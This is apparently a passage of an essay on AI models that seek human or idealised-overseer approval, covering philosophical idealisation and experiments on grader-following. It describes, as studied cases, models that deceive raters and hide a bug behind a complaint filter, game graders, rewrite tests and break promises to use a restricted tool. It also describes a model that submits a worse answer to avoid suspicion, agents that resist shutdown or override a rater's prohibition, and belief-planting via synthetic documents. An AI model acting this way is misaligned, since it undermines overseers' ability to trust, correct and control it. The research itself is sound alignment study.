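The first ratings, given at the end of the conversation, are almost equal, so people could not tell which chatbot had served them better until they learned what they had bought. This supports the first half of the billing example, in which a later verdict favours honest work because the agent can't hide the results.

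The experiment compares kinds of feedback and doesn't show what goals either chatbot had. Training on simulated consequences could encourage longer-term goals. Carlsmith notes that a supervisor who predicted consequences perfectly could produce the same weight updates as one who waited for them, so developers might train a model to pursue distant results even if every episode is short. MONA also relies on forecasts, but its overseer is supposed to understand why each step will help.

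Hindsight also helps only where the evaluator learns something new. In the human study, people who decided against buying learned nothing more, so they could not use their second ratings to mark down a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good product. Buyers always learned the truth, because the chatbot could not alter the products or intercept news about them. With the billing agent's complaint filter, the evaluator is no longer sure to learn the truth. A simulator would still expose the bug if it simulated what happened to the customers and showed the rater the result. If it predicted only what the rater would see after a month, it would reproduce the effect of the filter, and the rater would give option E its 9.

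## Approval from an idealised, reflective overseer

A model could also seek the approval that an overseer would give if it had more time, more knowledge or better tools than any actual rater has. Let I(a) be that overseer's verdict on action a. The model chooses the action with the highest expected value of I(a), which it can do whether or not anyone rates its work.

In the billing example, the rater gives the polished report an 8 because the bug stays hidden. An overseer who had read all the code and followed the customers' accounts for a year might give it a 1. The complaint filter in option E would not raise that score, because this overseer would know about the filter too. In theory, a model that seeks an idealised overseer's approval gains nothing from flattery or concealment. But someone has to decide which hypothetical overseer the model should serve, and the model has to guess what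 that overseer would say.

### Evaluators that exist only in a definition

Carlsmith distinguishes fixed reward processes from changeable ones, and concrete processes from "platonic" ones. A concrete process physically happens, as when a rater fills in a form, while a platonic process is an abstraction, such as what hypothetical evaluators would think. For example, a model in 2024 might still try to satisfy the reward process from 2023. That process is platonic because nobody runs it any more and the model's goal is the result it would have given.

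An idealised overseer is hypothetical, so the model can't bribe or threaten it. Carlsmith thinks a model that cares about a concrete evaluation process has a relatively clear incentive to intervene in it, while a model with a hypothetical evaluator is harder to predict. He still worries that a hypothetical evaluator would encourage power-seeking, because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

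How far this worry applies depends on whether the model judges each action separately or adds up approval over time. Suppose developers decide to shut the billing agent down. Its idealised overseer would rate cooperation 10 and resistance 0, but if the agent resists, it can expect to do 100 more jobs rated 6 each. If the agent maximises total approval, it compares 10 with 600 and resists, even though its overseer would condemn the resistance. If it judges each action only by that action's rating, it cooperates, and it seeks power only when it thinks the overseer would approve.

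The model may also be able to influence the hypothetical verdict by changing the real person the overseer is based on. Suppose the goal is "what my rater would say after a year of thought". If flattery has changed the rater's standards, the rater may reach a different verdict after that year. A model that predicts the verdict from the rater as they will be after its action therefore has a motive to manipulate them first. Predicting from the rater as they were before the action removes this motive, as the present-verdict rule does.

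### From Firth's observer to a few hours at a desk

Philosophers used hypothetical judges long before AI researchers did. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine them vividly, has no personal interests or passions that favour anyone, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Ideal-adviser theories instead hold that what is good for a person is what a better-informed version of that person would advise them to want. They rely on the adviser's advice rather than the adviser's own wants, which may not suit the person being advised. For example, someone going to the cinema should look up the film times, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look.

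A model could aim at either kind of approval, and the results might differ. If the billing rater owns shares in the company, a better-informed version of the rater might still want the company to keep money that customers overpaid, while Firth's observer would have no financial interest in the decision.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to machines under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and would follow those wishes where they agree. For example, someone might reach for a glass of bleach that they believe is water. An AI that copies human choices would hand them the glass, while one that acts on the person's values and its own knowledge would bring them water.

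The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy "indirect normativity". EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state such a goal precisely. His definition involves a hypothetical person who deliberates with the help of a computer, and it amounts to code that would output a utility value if anyone could run it for long enough. As far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

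Christiano later explained his concern that an AI might become able to acquire power without being able to reason about anything as abstract as this definition. He was also concerned that the hypothetical people would be so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions.

Christiano's 2014 proposal is more modest, because the agent, Arthur, only has to predict what his overseer, Hugh, would say after a few hours of thought. *Approval directed agents* points out that an overseer who judges outcomes directly must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe, while Hugh only has to judge the next action. Christiano would start with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthen both together, giving Hugh computers, assistants and more time to think. He expected this to lead to the intended ideal as long as each overseer approves of a more powerful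 successor and can recognise real improvements.

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes these two aims as maximising E[U(w)] and E[U′(a)]. U(w) is how good someone would judge a whole world w to be after idealised reflection, and U′(a) is how good they would judge a single action a to be after the same reflection. He leaves open whether the goal about actions could replace the goal about worlds.

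Extra knowledge can also make an overseer's ratings misleading. In an example from *Approval directed agents*, an AI agent, Arthur, must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. Its overseer, Hugh, knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh should give low ratings to behaviour that is risky given what Arthur knows, or make his ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be. If a needless detour lowered the rating by only 0.005, it would score 0.995 and Arthur would take it.

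### What reflection might do to the overseer

Long thought could also change what the overseer cares about. Christiano himself points out that someone who thinks for a very long time, or who finds that they are inside a thought experiment, may come to care less about the real world or become convinced that they are living in a simulation. He considers this a particularly severe problem for his 2012 definition, which involves what he calls a "truly outlandish process of reflection". He suggests asking instead what the overseer would say after a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions. The overseer's values are unlikely to change in that time, and the result is easier to predict, but the overseer is also less likely to notice mistakes.

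Reflection also gives the overseer time to think about the AI. A reader of Christiano's 2012 proposal worried that this would let the AI influence the hypothetical overseer. If the overseer can predict how the AI will respond to different definitions of value, those responses may affect which definition the overseer chooses, and the AI could benefit from one that is easy to satisfy. Another reader replied that the hypothetical process should take no input from the AI and should avoid simulating it. Christiano answered that once the hypothetical overseers were powerful enough, they would let the AI into the process, because that is how they would control it. A hypothetical overseer is therefore safe from influence only if it ignores the AI or can reason about the AI without being outwitted.

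A specification error could create an overseer with motives of its own. Suppose Hugh tries to describe himself to Arthur and accidentally describes some other intelligent being. That being would lose its influence if Hugh noticed the mistake, so it has a reason to approve only of actions that look reasonable to him. Arthur would then be motivated to deceive the real Hugh. Christiano thinks a wrong description would probably be harmless, because it is unlikely to match another mind of Hugh's intelligence. He is less confident about agents that learn from examples, because the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that imitates them in order to influence Arthur.

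Even a correctly specified overseer may become impossible to understand. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He says that they probably aren't conscious and that he can't explain their appeal to the original Joe, but that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The original Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or lost touch with what Joe cares about.

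On the view Carlsmith is examining, the idealised judgement itself makes something valuable for Joe, so there is no independent standard of good values against which Joe could check galaxy Joe's conclusion. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but would afterwards think it had revealed a better way to live. The idealisation has to either include the novel or leave it out, and the order in which someone has such experiences may also affect the values they end up with.

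Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, but that this doesn't give them a single correct answer to defer to. In a comment on the essay, Christiano agreed that idealised judgement doesn't work as a definition of what is good. He still thought it useful to proceed by "little baby steps", with each version of a person endorsing the next. The early steps might remove urgent dangers such as extinction, leaving people better placed to decide how to continue. He added that even apparently simple steps involve value judgements, because people have conflicting desires and different kinds of reflection could strengthen different ones.

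The phrase "approval on reflection" is therefore not exact enough to specify a model's goal. Two models could both seek the billing rater's approval on reflection but disagree about whether to assume that the idealised rater has read the novel.

### Can anyone be fully informed?

Giving the overseer full information may not settle the matter. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that it is unworkable to define what is good for a person as what they would want if fully informed, partly because some experiences rule out others. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his earlier example of first kisses. An adviser who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience another one as someone who has never kissed anybody.

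One solution is for the adviser to live each possible life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life alongside thousands of others may be very unlike living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. An adviser who stayed sane might find ordinary life so limited by comparison that they would advise the actual person to die. The adviser's judgements could also change over time, and it is unclear which ones should count.

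In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati raised related doubts about whether one person could take in all the perspectives that full information requires. A person's character affects what they can appreciate, and an adviser who had changed enough to appreciate every possible life might no longer have special authority over what is good for the original person. Disagreement becomes harder to avoid with several advisers. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) notes that theories based on a community of ideal advisers need a way to combine the advisers' preferences, and asks whether the advisers could still disagree after idealisation.

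One reply to Sobel, from defenders of extrapolated volition, is that an AI needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for people, whereas a philosophical definition of a person's good has to give the right answer in every case. They suggest using a parliament, an idea inspired by Bostrom, in which simulated versions of a person who had developed along different paths would vote and trade with each other. No single member would have to live every life, and the members would have a procedure for settling disagreements. However, no member could compare all the lives, and if most of the possible paths led to madness, a randomly chosen parliament might be mad.

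In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and concludes that it assumes the ideal judge must never err. Without that assumption, an adviser can judge lives from incomplete information, as people do every day. A commenter there compares Alice, who spends her only day alive reading a good book, with Bob, who spends his being beaten up by baboons. Someone can prefer Alice's life without a method for ranking all possible lives.

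This reply works well for many of the decisions a model would make. Almost any sensible version of the billing rater would object to a hidden bug, so the agent doesn't need to know which version is the right one. Sobel's objections are stronger when the agent's choice affects what sort of people its users become. In Carroll and colleagues' example of the man who grows to hate being a poet, his earlier and later selves give conflicting advice.

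In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why idealised responses should count for more than actual ones. He compares idealisation to looking after a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to improve the watch. Enoch argues that someone who thinks a person's responses determine what is valuable faces the same problem, because idealising those responses seems to assume an independent right answer for them to match.

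Sobel replies that the independent facts are facts about the options, not about their value. Someone testing which ice cream a person prefers might have them clean their palate between flavours. This ensures that the person is responding to the ice cream and not to a trace of toothpaste, without assuming that any flavour is really the best. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option as it really is. Sobel thus answers Enoch's charge that there is no rationale for idealisation, but he acknowledges that serious objections to full-information theories remain, including his own earlier ones.

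Sobel's reply supports telling the overseer more about what an action would do, such as telling the billing rater about the bug. It gives less support to changes that would make the overseer a different sort of judge, such as giving the rater new ambitions or vastly greater intelligence.

### A perfect judge and an imperfect guess

Turner thinks that his argument against models that seek high evaluations also applies to idealised evaluators. Such a model could exploit an evaluator's flaws without physically tampering with the evaluator. For example, if it searched for plans that Albert Einstein would rate highly after thinking about them for a while, it could find one that exploits a flaw in his judgement, even though Einstein is dead. Turner applies the same argument to a hypothetical superintelligence based on extrapolated human values. He accepts that there could be an abstract evaluator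 that gives its highest rating to a plan people really want, but he doesn't expect anyone to find such an evaluator.

Turner objects to optimising an idealised judge's ratings, but not to every use of such a judge. He exempts an AI that correctly works out which program wise and altruistic designers would recommend, runs that program and then shuts itself off. This AI uses an idealised judgement once to find out what to do, and never searches for plans that the judge would overrate. Turner gives the scheme almost no chance of being ready in time.

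His objection is strongest when the idealised evaluator is only a little better than a person. Even after a few hours of thought, Hugh would have blind spots that a capable agent could predict and exploit. An overseer who knew everything and judged well would give high ratings only to actions that deserved them. But the model can't consult such an overseer and has to rely on its own estimate of I(a), which adds another source of error.

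If the model finds a flaw in Hugh's judgement, exploiting it serves the model's goal, because the flaw affects what Hugh would approve. But if the model finds that it has misunderstood Hugh, exploiting the mistake would not help, because Hugh would not really approve. The model therefore has a reason to correct errors in its estimate, though errors it hasn't noticed can still mislead it. When it picks the plan with the highest estimated approval, it tends to pick one it has overestimated, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

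A careful model could allow for this by trusting its estimates less when they are unreliable. Suppose true verdicts on possible plans follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 1, and the model's errors are also normally distributed and independent of the true verdicts. Its best guess at the true verdict is then

5 + (estimate − 5) / (1 + error variance)

For a familiar plan with an estimate of 6 and an error variance of 0.25, this gives 5.8. For a strange plan with an estimate of 9 and an error variance of 9, it gives 5.4. The model should therefore choose the familiar plan, despite its lower initial estimate. But the model gets this right only if it knows how unreliable each estimate is, which is hard to learn because the idealised overseer never gives a verdict to check the estimates against.

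Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, objected that no feedback would correct the approval of the imagined role models in Byrnes's account of pride if it drifted away from what is actually good. Dai also could not think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. He thought people in those fields mainly want approval from living people.

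Byrnes replied that if a few people sometimes act on their self-image, then a brain can work that way and he can try to learn how, so he wasn't interested in what most people mainly do. He added that he had no plan for aligning AI and was studying people as examples of how motivation works. He also thought this kind of self-image develops from a lifetime of experiencing other people's approval.

Byrnes's reply reasonably answers whether imagined approval can motivate anyone, but it leaves Dai's question about correction open. Experience with real people might give a model a good initial picture of its overseer. Nothing in Byrnes's account keeps that picture accurate once the model meets situations those people never considered. The billing agent can learn from bank records that it was wrong about the program, but there is no record of what the rater would have concluded after a year of thought.

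A model's predictions are easier to check against a modestly idealised overseer than against a fully informed one, which developers can't produce. They can sometimes give a real rater a few hours, the complete code and some assistants, then compare the rater's judgement with the model's prediction. *Approval directed agents* recommends that in high-stakes situations Hugh, the overseer, should sometimes make Arthur, the agent, consult him even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur would then be in the habit of asking when it is confident but wrong. This works only for questions that the real Hugh can judge, so it can't show whether Arthur correctly predicts what a much wiser overseer would approve of.

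### When the present rater says no

The table compares the idealised overseer with the two ways of using an actual rater: the verdict given after the action and the present rater's verdict on the plan.

| | Actual rater, after the action | Present rater, judging the plan | Idealised overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to manipulate the evaluator | Strong if manipulation improves the verdict | None if the rater would object | None if the definition starts from the person before the action |
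| Room for fooling | Anything the rater can't see or understand | The same | Remaining flaws in the overseer's judgement; the model's own estimate may also be wrong |
| Response to correction by actual people | Follows new standards, but may try to prevent the change | Follows new standards once the rater holds them | Treats the correction as evidence and may overrule it |
| Closeness to an outcome goal | Low where work can look better than it is | Depends on how well the rater foresees results | High if the overseer knows the results and judges by them |

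If the idealised overseer knows every consequence and rates actions only by their consequences, its approval, I(a), ranks actions just as an outcome-directed model with the overseer's values would. A model that seeks this approval cares much less about how its work looks to actual people, and it has a reason to disobey them when it thinks they are mistaken.

Suppose the billing agent discovers that the company owes refunds to 2,000 customers. The rater has forbidden it to pay anyone until the finance department agrees, which will take a month. The agent thinks a wiser overseer would let it pay at once. The rater would give 6 for waiting and 0 for paying, so an agent that wants the present rater's approval waits. An agent that wants the idealised overseer's approval would also get 6 for waiting, but it would get 9 for paying if that overseer would allow it and 0 otherwise. If the probability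 that the overseer would allow it is p, paying has an expected score of 9p, which is higher than the score for waiting when p is above 2/3.

The agent may easily overestimate p. Suppose it meets 1,000 such prohibitions, of which a wiser overseer would lift only 50, and it judges each one correctly 90 per cent of the time. It will correctly decide that 45 of the 50 should go, and wrongly decide the same about 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 prohibitions it wants to ignore, or about 32 per cent, are mistaken. If the agent treats its 90 per cent accuracy as 90 per cent confidence, it will pay the refunds, whereas it would wait if it allowed for how rarely the rater's prohibitions are mistaken.

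The agent could also ask the rater to reconsider. Suppose asking is worth 8 if the wiser overseer would allow the payment and 6 if not, so its expected value is 6 + 2p. Asking is then better than waiting if there is any chance that the prohibition is mistaken, and better than paying unless p is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. The overconfident agent is 90 per cent sure that the wiser overseer would allow the payment, so it still pays without permission.

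An overseer who valued obedience to the actual rater could prevent this. If it rated unauthorised payment no higher than 5 even when the refunds were justified, the agent would never pay without permission. But a fully informed overseer would know whether the agent was right, and might see no reason to give a correct decision a low rating. Like Hugh at the bridge, it would have to rate the action by what the agent could have known, and the agent would have to predict that it would. If developers decide that the agent has misjudged the wiser overseer and try to retrain it, the agent will decide whether to cooperate using the same mistaken model of that overseer.

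## Experiments on whether models follow what they think the grader wants

Actual graders are easier to study than an idealised overseer, which never gives a verdict. If a model is trying to win its grader's approval, changing what it believes the grader wants should change what it does. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported testing this on checkpoints (saved copies) of an OpenAI model. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

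### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

A model's written reasoning is a poor measure of whether it follows what it thinks the grader wants. In tests designed to tempt two of the checkpoints, the final action served the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts, but only 30 to 32 per cent contained reasoning about the grader. The models therefore sometimes acted for the grader without writing about it.

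Telling the model in the prompt what its grader wants is easy but unreliable. A capable model may recognise the request as a test and side with the user because it expects the real graders to reward that. When Højmark and colleagues tried this method, they often detected grader-following but couldn't establish whether an early or a late checkpoint followed the grader more. The late checkpoint reasoned more about being tested and was less responsive to instructions in general.

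The experiments used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks written as if a false claim were true. The model learns the claim as background knowledge, and the later test doesn't mention it. Each belief required about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens (pieces of words). The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on it, because the model might then have simply imitated that behaviour.

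Most of the claims were about Python style choices where neither option is more correct. A program can build a list with a compact expression, called a list comprehension, or with an explicit loop. It can put text in single or double quotation marks, and catch errors or stop when one occurs.

Changing one of a model's beliefs isn't enough to show whom it is trying to please. If a model starts writing list comprehensions after coming to believe that its grader rewards them, it may want to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and it confounded their first trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Its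 behaviour changed about as much whichever authority the documents were about.

The solution was to give each model two opposing beliefs. One copy trains on documents in which the grader G wants a feature f and another authority D wants its opposite, ¬f. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is the share of answers that have feature f, the measure is

gap = R(G wants f, D wants ¬f) − R(G wants ¬f, D wants f)

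A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero, because its usual preference for comprehensions appears in both terms and cancels out. The other authority was the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The team included EU law as a control, since a coding model has little reason to follow it.

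Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move. The main results therefore use differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate. A given change in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting rate.

### Checking the method on models with a known aim

Højmark and colleagues first built three models with known aims, because nobody knows in advance what a real model is aiming at. They started from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and prompted it to act for the grader, the users or the leadership in tasks where the three wanted different things. They kept the transcripts in which it acted for the party named in the prompt, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party seemed like its own wish, and trained a separate model on each party's transcripts.

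On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the aim of all three models. The model built to please graders had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the model built to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to the model, because gpt-oss-120b already favoured graders and the training only partly changed that. This is plausible, since the extra training did move the gap towards users. Still, outside the simplest tasks, the method reliably recovered only two of the three aims.

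The check also showed that a model's aims can affect what it recalls. After training on documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions and the leadership favoured loops, the model built to please the leadership correctly stated the EU preference only 27 per cent of the time. An identical model trained on the EU documents alone got it right every time. In 18 per cent of the answers examined more closely, the model recalled both preferences but gave the leadership's.

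### Grader-following over an o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

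Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities (users, leadership and EU law) grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The team puts the probability of growth above 99.9 per cent in each case. The gaps among the other three changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every kind of authority. The trend was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of coding tasks built around ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

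Other changes during training might explain the trend. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents' contents in its reasoning more often, so it may just have been better at remembering them. When the team counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7 per cent. But on ten of the task sets this filter kept at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check rests on few cases. Longer reasoning did not explain the growth, which also appeared when the gap was measured in plain percentage points. The team didn't test whether coding tasks make models think of graders more readily than of users or executives. They suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code.

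The phrase "siding with the grader" also suggests a more deliberate choice than the checkpoints' reasoning often showed. When the o3 checkpoints mentioned anyone's preferences while working, they almost always mentioned the grader's. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint remembered that the grader liked single quotation marks and never considered that the leadership wanted double ones. When asked directly, the checkpoints could usually state both preferences. A model that thinks only of its grader while working is a concern for developers, but this is different from considering the developers' wishes and rejecting them.

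### Breaking a promise for the grader

In the experiment on honesty, the late checkpoint sometimes did weigh those wishes. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other version, their preferences were swapped. The model then had to complete a coding job that required a restricted editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

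| Checkpoint | Promise broken: grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds in the table were calculated from the rounded percentages. In one transcript, which the team picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even if the task succeeds. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests and would fail unfinished work. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then made the promise and used the tool.

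The documents themselves also discouraged promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest overall. In the early checkpoint, both versions pushed the rate of promise-breaking well below its level before the extra training. In the late checkpoint, only the version with an honesty-rewarding grader did, and the other barely changed the rate. The late checkpoint's large gap therefore comes mainly from a model that normally broke its promise and stopped when it believed the grader would reward honesty. The experiment doesn't show that believing in a ruthless grader made an honest model lie. The result would fit a model that already assumed its grader cared only about finished work.

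The late checkpoint broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Its honesty therefore went against its developer's wishes, as its deception did in the other condition. A developer who saw only the honest behaviour could easily mistake it for good values.

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a report to a regulator. Both tests are short, and all the o3 results come from a single training run. The team also trained only one copy for each combination of beliefs. When they repeated one style experiment five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within a 4-point range. However, the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more.

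### Models trained to cheat on tests

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on two models they hadn't built, both from Redwood Research, that rewrite tests. They compared each model's choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks with that of the model it came from.

| Model | Average gap in the grader's favour before training to cheat | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
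| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned the cheating more thoroughly and reasoned more openly about reward, which matches the difference in the table. The synthetic documents had nothing to do with rewriting test files. If the models had learned only to rewrite those files, their beliefs about which loops a grader prefers should not have influenced them more after training. The training therefore seems to have taught at least gpt-oss-120b something broader about satisfying graders. The evidence from Kimi K2.5 is weaker, and its gap in coding style did not grow consistently on the promise-breaking tasks.

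In an earlier experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used synthetic documents to train a model to exploit what it believed reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues, the researchers instilled beliefs about those preferences and found that models then behaved accordingly. This is good evidence that a language model can have such a goal and pursue it using facts learned from documents. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training produces the goal, because the researchers set out to create it, whereas grader-following in the o3 run grew without anyone aiming for it.

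### Signs of grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in its own models during training, without implanting any beliefs. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that early training snapshots sometimes speculated about graders in tasks that never mentioned one. Asked to schedule a social media post, one snapshot listed what "the grader probably checks". In another task, the user wanted a lesson published automatically on a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about it, the snapshot guessed that the grader's clock might be behind.

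Anthropic concluded that the model at this stage put appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding. It found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model, Opus 4.8, which was more honest than its predecessors on some tests despite having thought about graders during training. When summarising flawed coding work, for example, Opus 4.8 failed to mention important problems 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.6 per cent for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

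In a biosecurity test with two conflicting requirements, a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests prioritized the requirement that was easier to check. It reasoned that the grader would certainly notice if it failed that requirement but probably couldn't verify the other.

Anthropic also looked for cases where the model was thinking about a grader without saying so. It used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short phrases, on 50 randomly chosen tokens from each of tens of thousands of training episodes. In about 5 per cent of episodes, the tool found signs that the model was thinking about a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In 0.5 per cent, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader, though this figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention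 grading. Anthropic does not consider these rates precise, and the 5 per cent could be too low because the tool examined only a small part of each episode.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, goes further by testing whether the awareness affects behaviour. The researchers studied a somewhat different version of the model on coding tasks, which they divided by how easily a model could exploit the AI graders that scored them. Grader awareness was more common in the tasks with easily exploited graders, and it rose there during training. Most of it was a passive expectation of being graded. The company blog Digital Applied (2026) reports grader awareness in about 24 per cent of episodes in these tasks, with 6 per cent actively exploitative, but these figures are second-hand and do not appear in the card's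 text.

The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with being graded. The model became less likely to present minor decisions as careful judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward on the same tasks also fell, so representing the grader seems to have helped it earn reward by making its work look conscientious. The content of its solutions changed little. Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour when it suppressed the patterns, and it found little grader awareness in transcripts of real use inside the company.

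Grader awareness can't fully explain these habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common, but awareness fell only modestly. A model can also know about its grader without seeking its approval, much as a student can know that an exam counts and still care about the subject. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat the Anthropic findings as consistent with their own, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

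### Approval or the recorded number

None of these experiments shows that a model wants approval in particular. The grader in the synthetic documents is an automated program that gives higher scores to code in a certain style. A model would write in that style whether it wanted the grader to judge its code favourably or just wanted the score. Similarly, an o3 checkpoint was asked for an odd number but also saw a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. It answered 4, which would have earned both the grader's approval and the reward.

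The method also does not distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from schemers, because both change their code when their beliefs about the grader change. The tests gave the models only a choice of style or a choice about a promise. The models could not change the grader's standards, so the results are not evidence about manipulation.

A case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Højmark and colleagues cite, comes closer to separating approval from score. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up some of its score to avoid an unfavourable judgement. But a model that cares only about its score would have reason to do the same if it expected to lose that score when caught.

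A variant of the contrastive method could separate the two goals. The documents would describe human raters who judge code, and a faulty script that turns their verdicts into the numbers used for training. In one version the raters prefer comprehensions, but the script stores higher numbers for loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure would be

gap = R(raters want f, number favours ¬f) − R(raters want ¬f, number favours f)

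A positive gap would mean the model follows the raters' approval, and a negative gap would mean it follows the recorded reward. A gap of zero would be ambiguous, since the model might follow both equally, follow neither or have failed to learn what the documents say. Two further comparisons, one between approval and what users want and the other between reward and what users want, would help distinguish these cases. The table gives the expected sign of each gap, where a plus means the model follows the first of the two things named.

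| What the model follows | Raters against number | Raters against users | Number against users |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Raters' approval | + | + | 0 |
| Recorded reward | − | 0 | + |
| Both equally | 0 | + | + |
| Users' wishes | 0 | − | − |
| None of them, or beliefs not absorbed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Belief transfer could spoil this design too. A model might infer that a company which leaves a faulty script running likes the results, or that someone will later correct the numbers to match the raters' opinions. The documents would have to state that the company doesn't care about the style and that the stored numbers are final. Researchers would also need to ask the model directly whether the verdict and the number differ. They could test the method by building one model to please raters and another to maximise the stored number, then checking that it gives the two opposite signs.

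Another pair of documents could test why a model wants approval. In one, the raters' verdicts affect the model's training and whether the company deploys it. In the other, the raters still judge the work, but the company doesn't use their verdicts. A model that values approval for its own sake should follow the raters in both cases, while one that wants approval only to avoid retraining or to be deployed should stop following them in the second, provided it believes the document.

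## Experiments on models trained to win human approval

Training on people's ratings has made models' wrong answers more convincing. In simulations, it has also taught models to treat easily pleased users differently from other users. Training that began with flattery has, in rare cases, led a model to edit its own reward. These experiments are better evidence about behaviour than about goals. Unlike the contrastive belief experiments, most of them don't change the model's beliefs about its evaluator. They only measure what the model does after training, so a learned habit could usually explain the results as well as a wish for approval could.

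### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate the output of models that are now several generations old. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

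For the reading task, the researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. This measure agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

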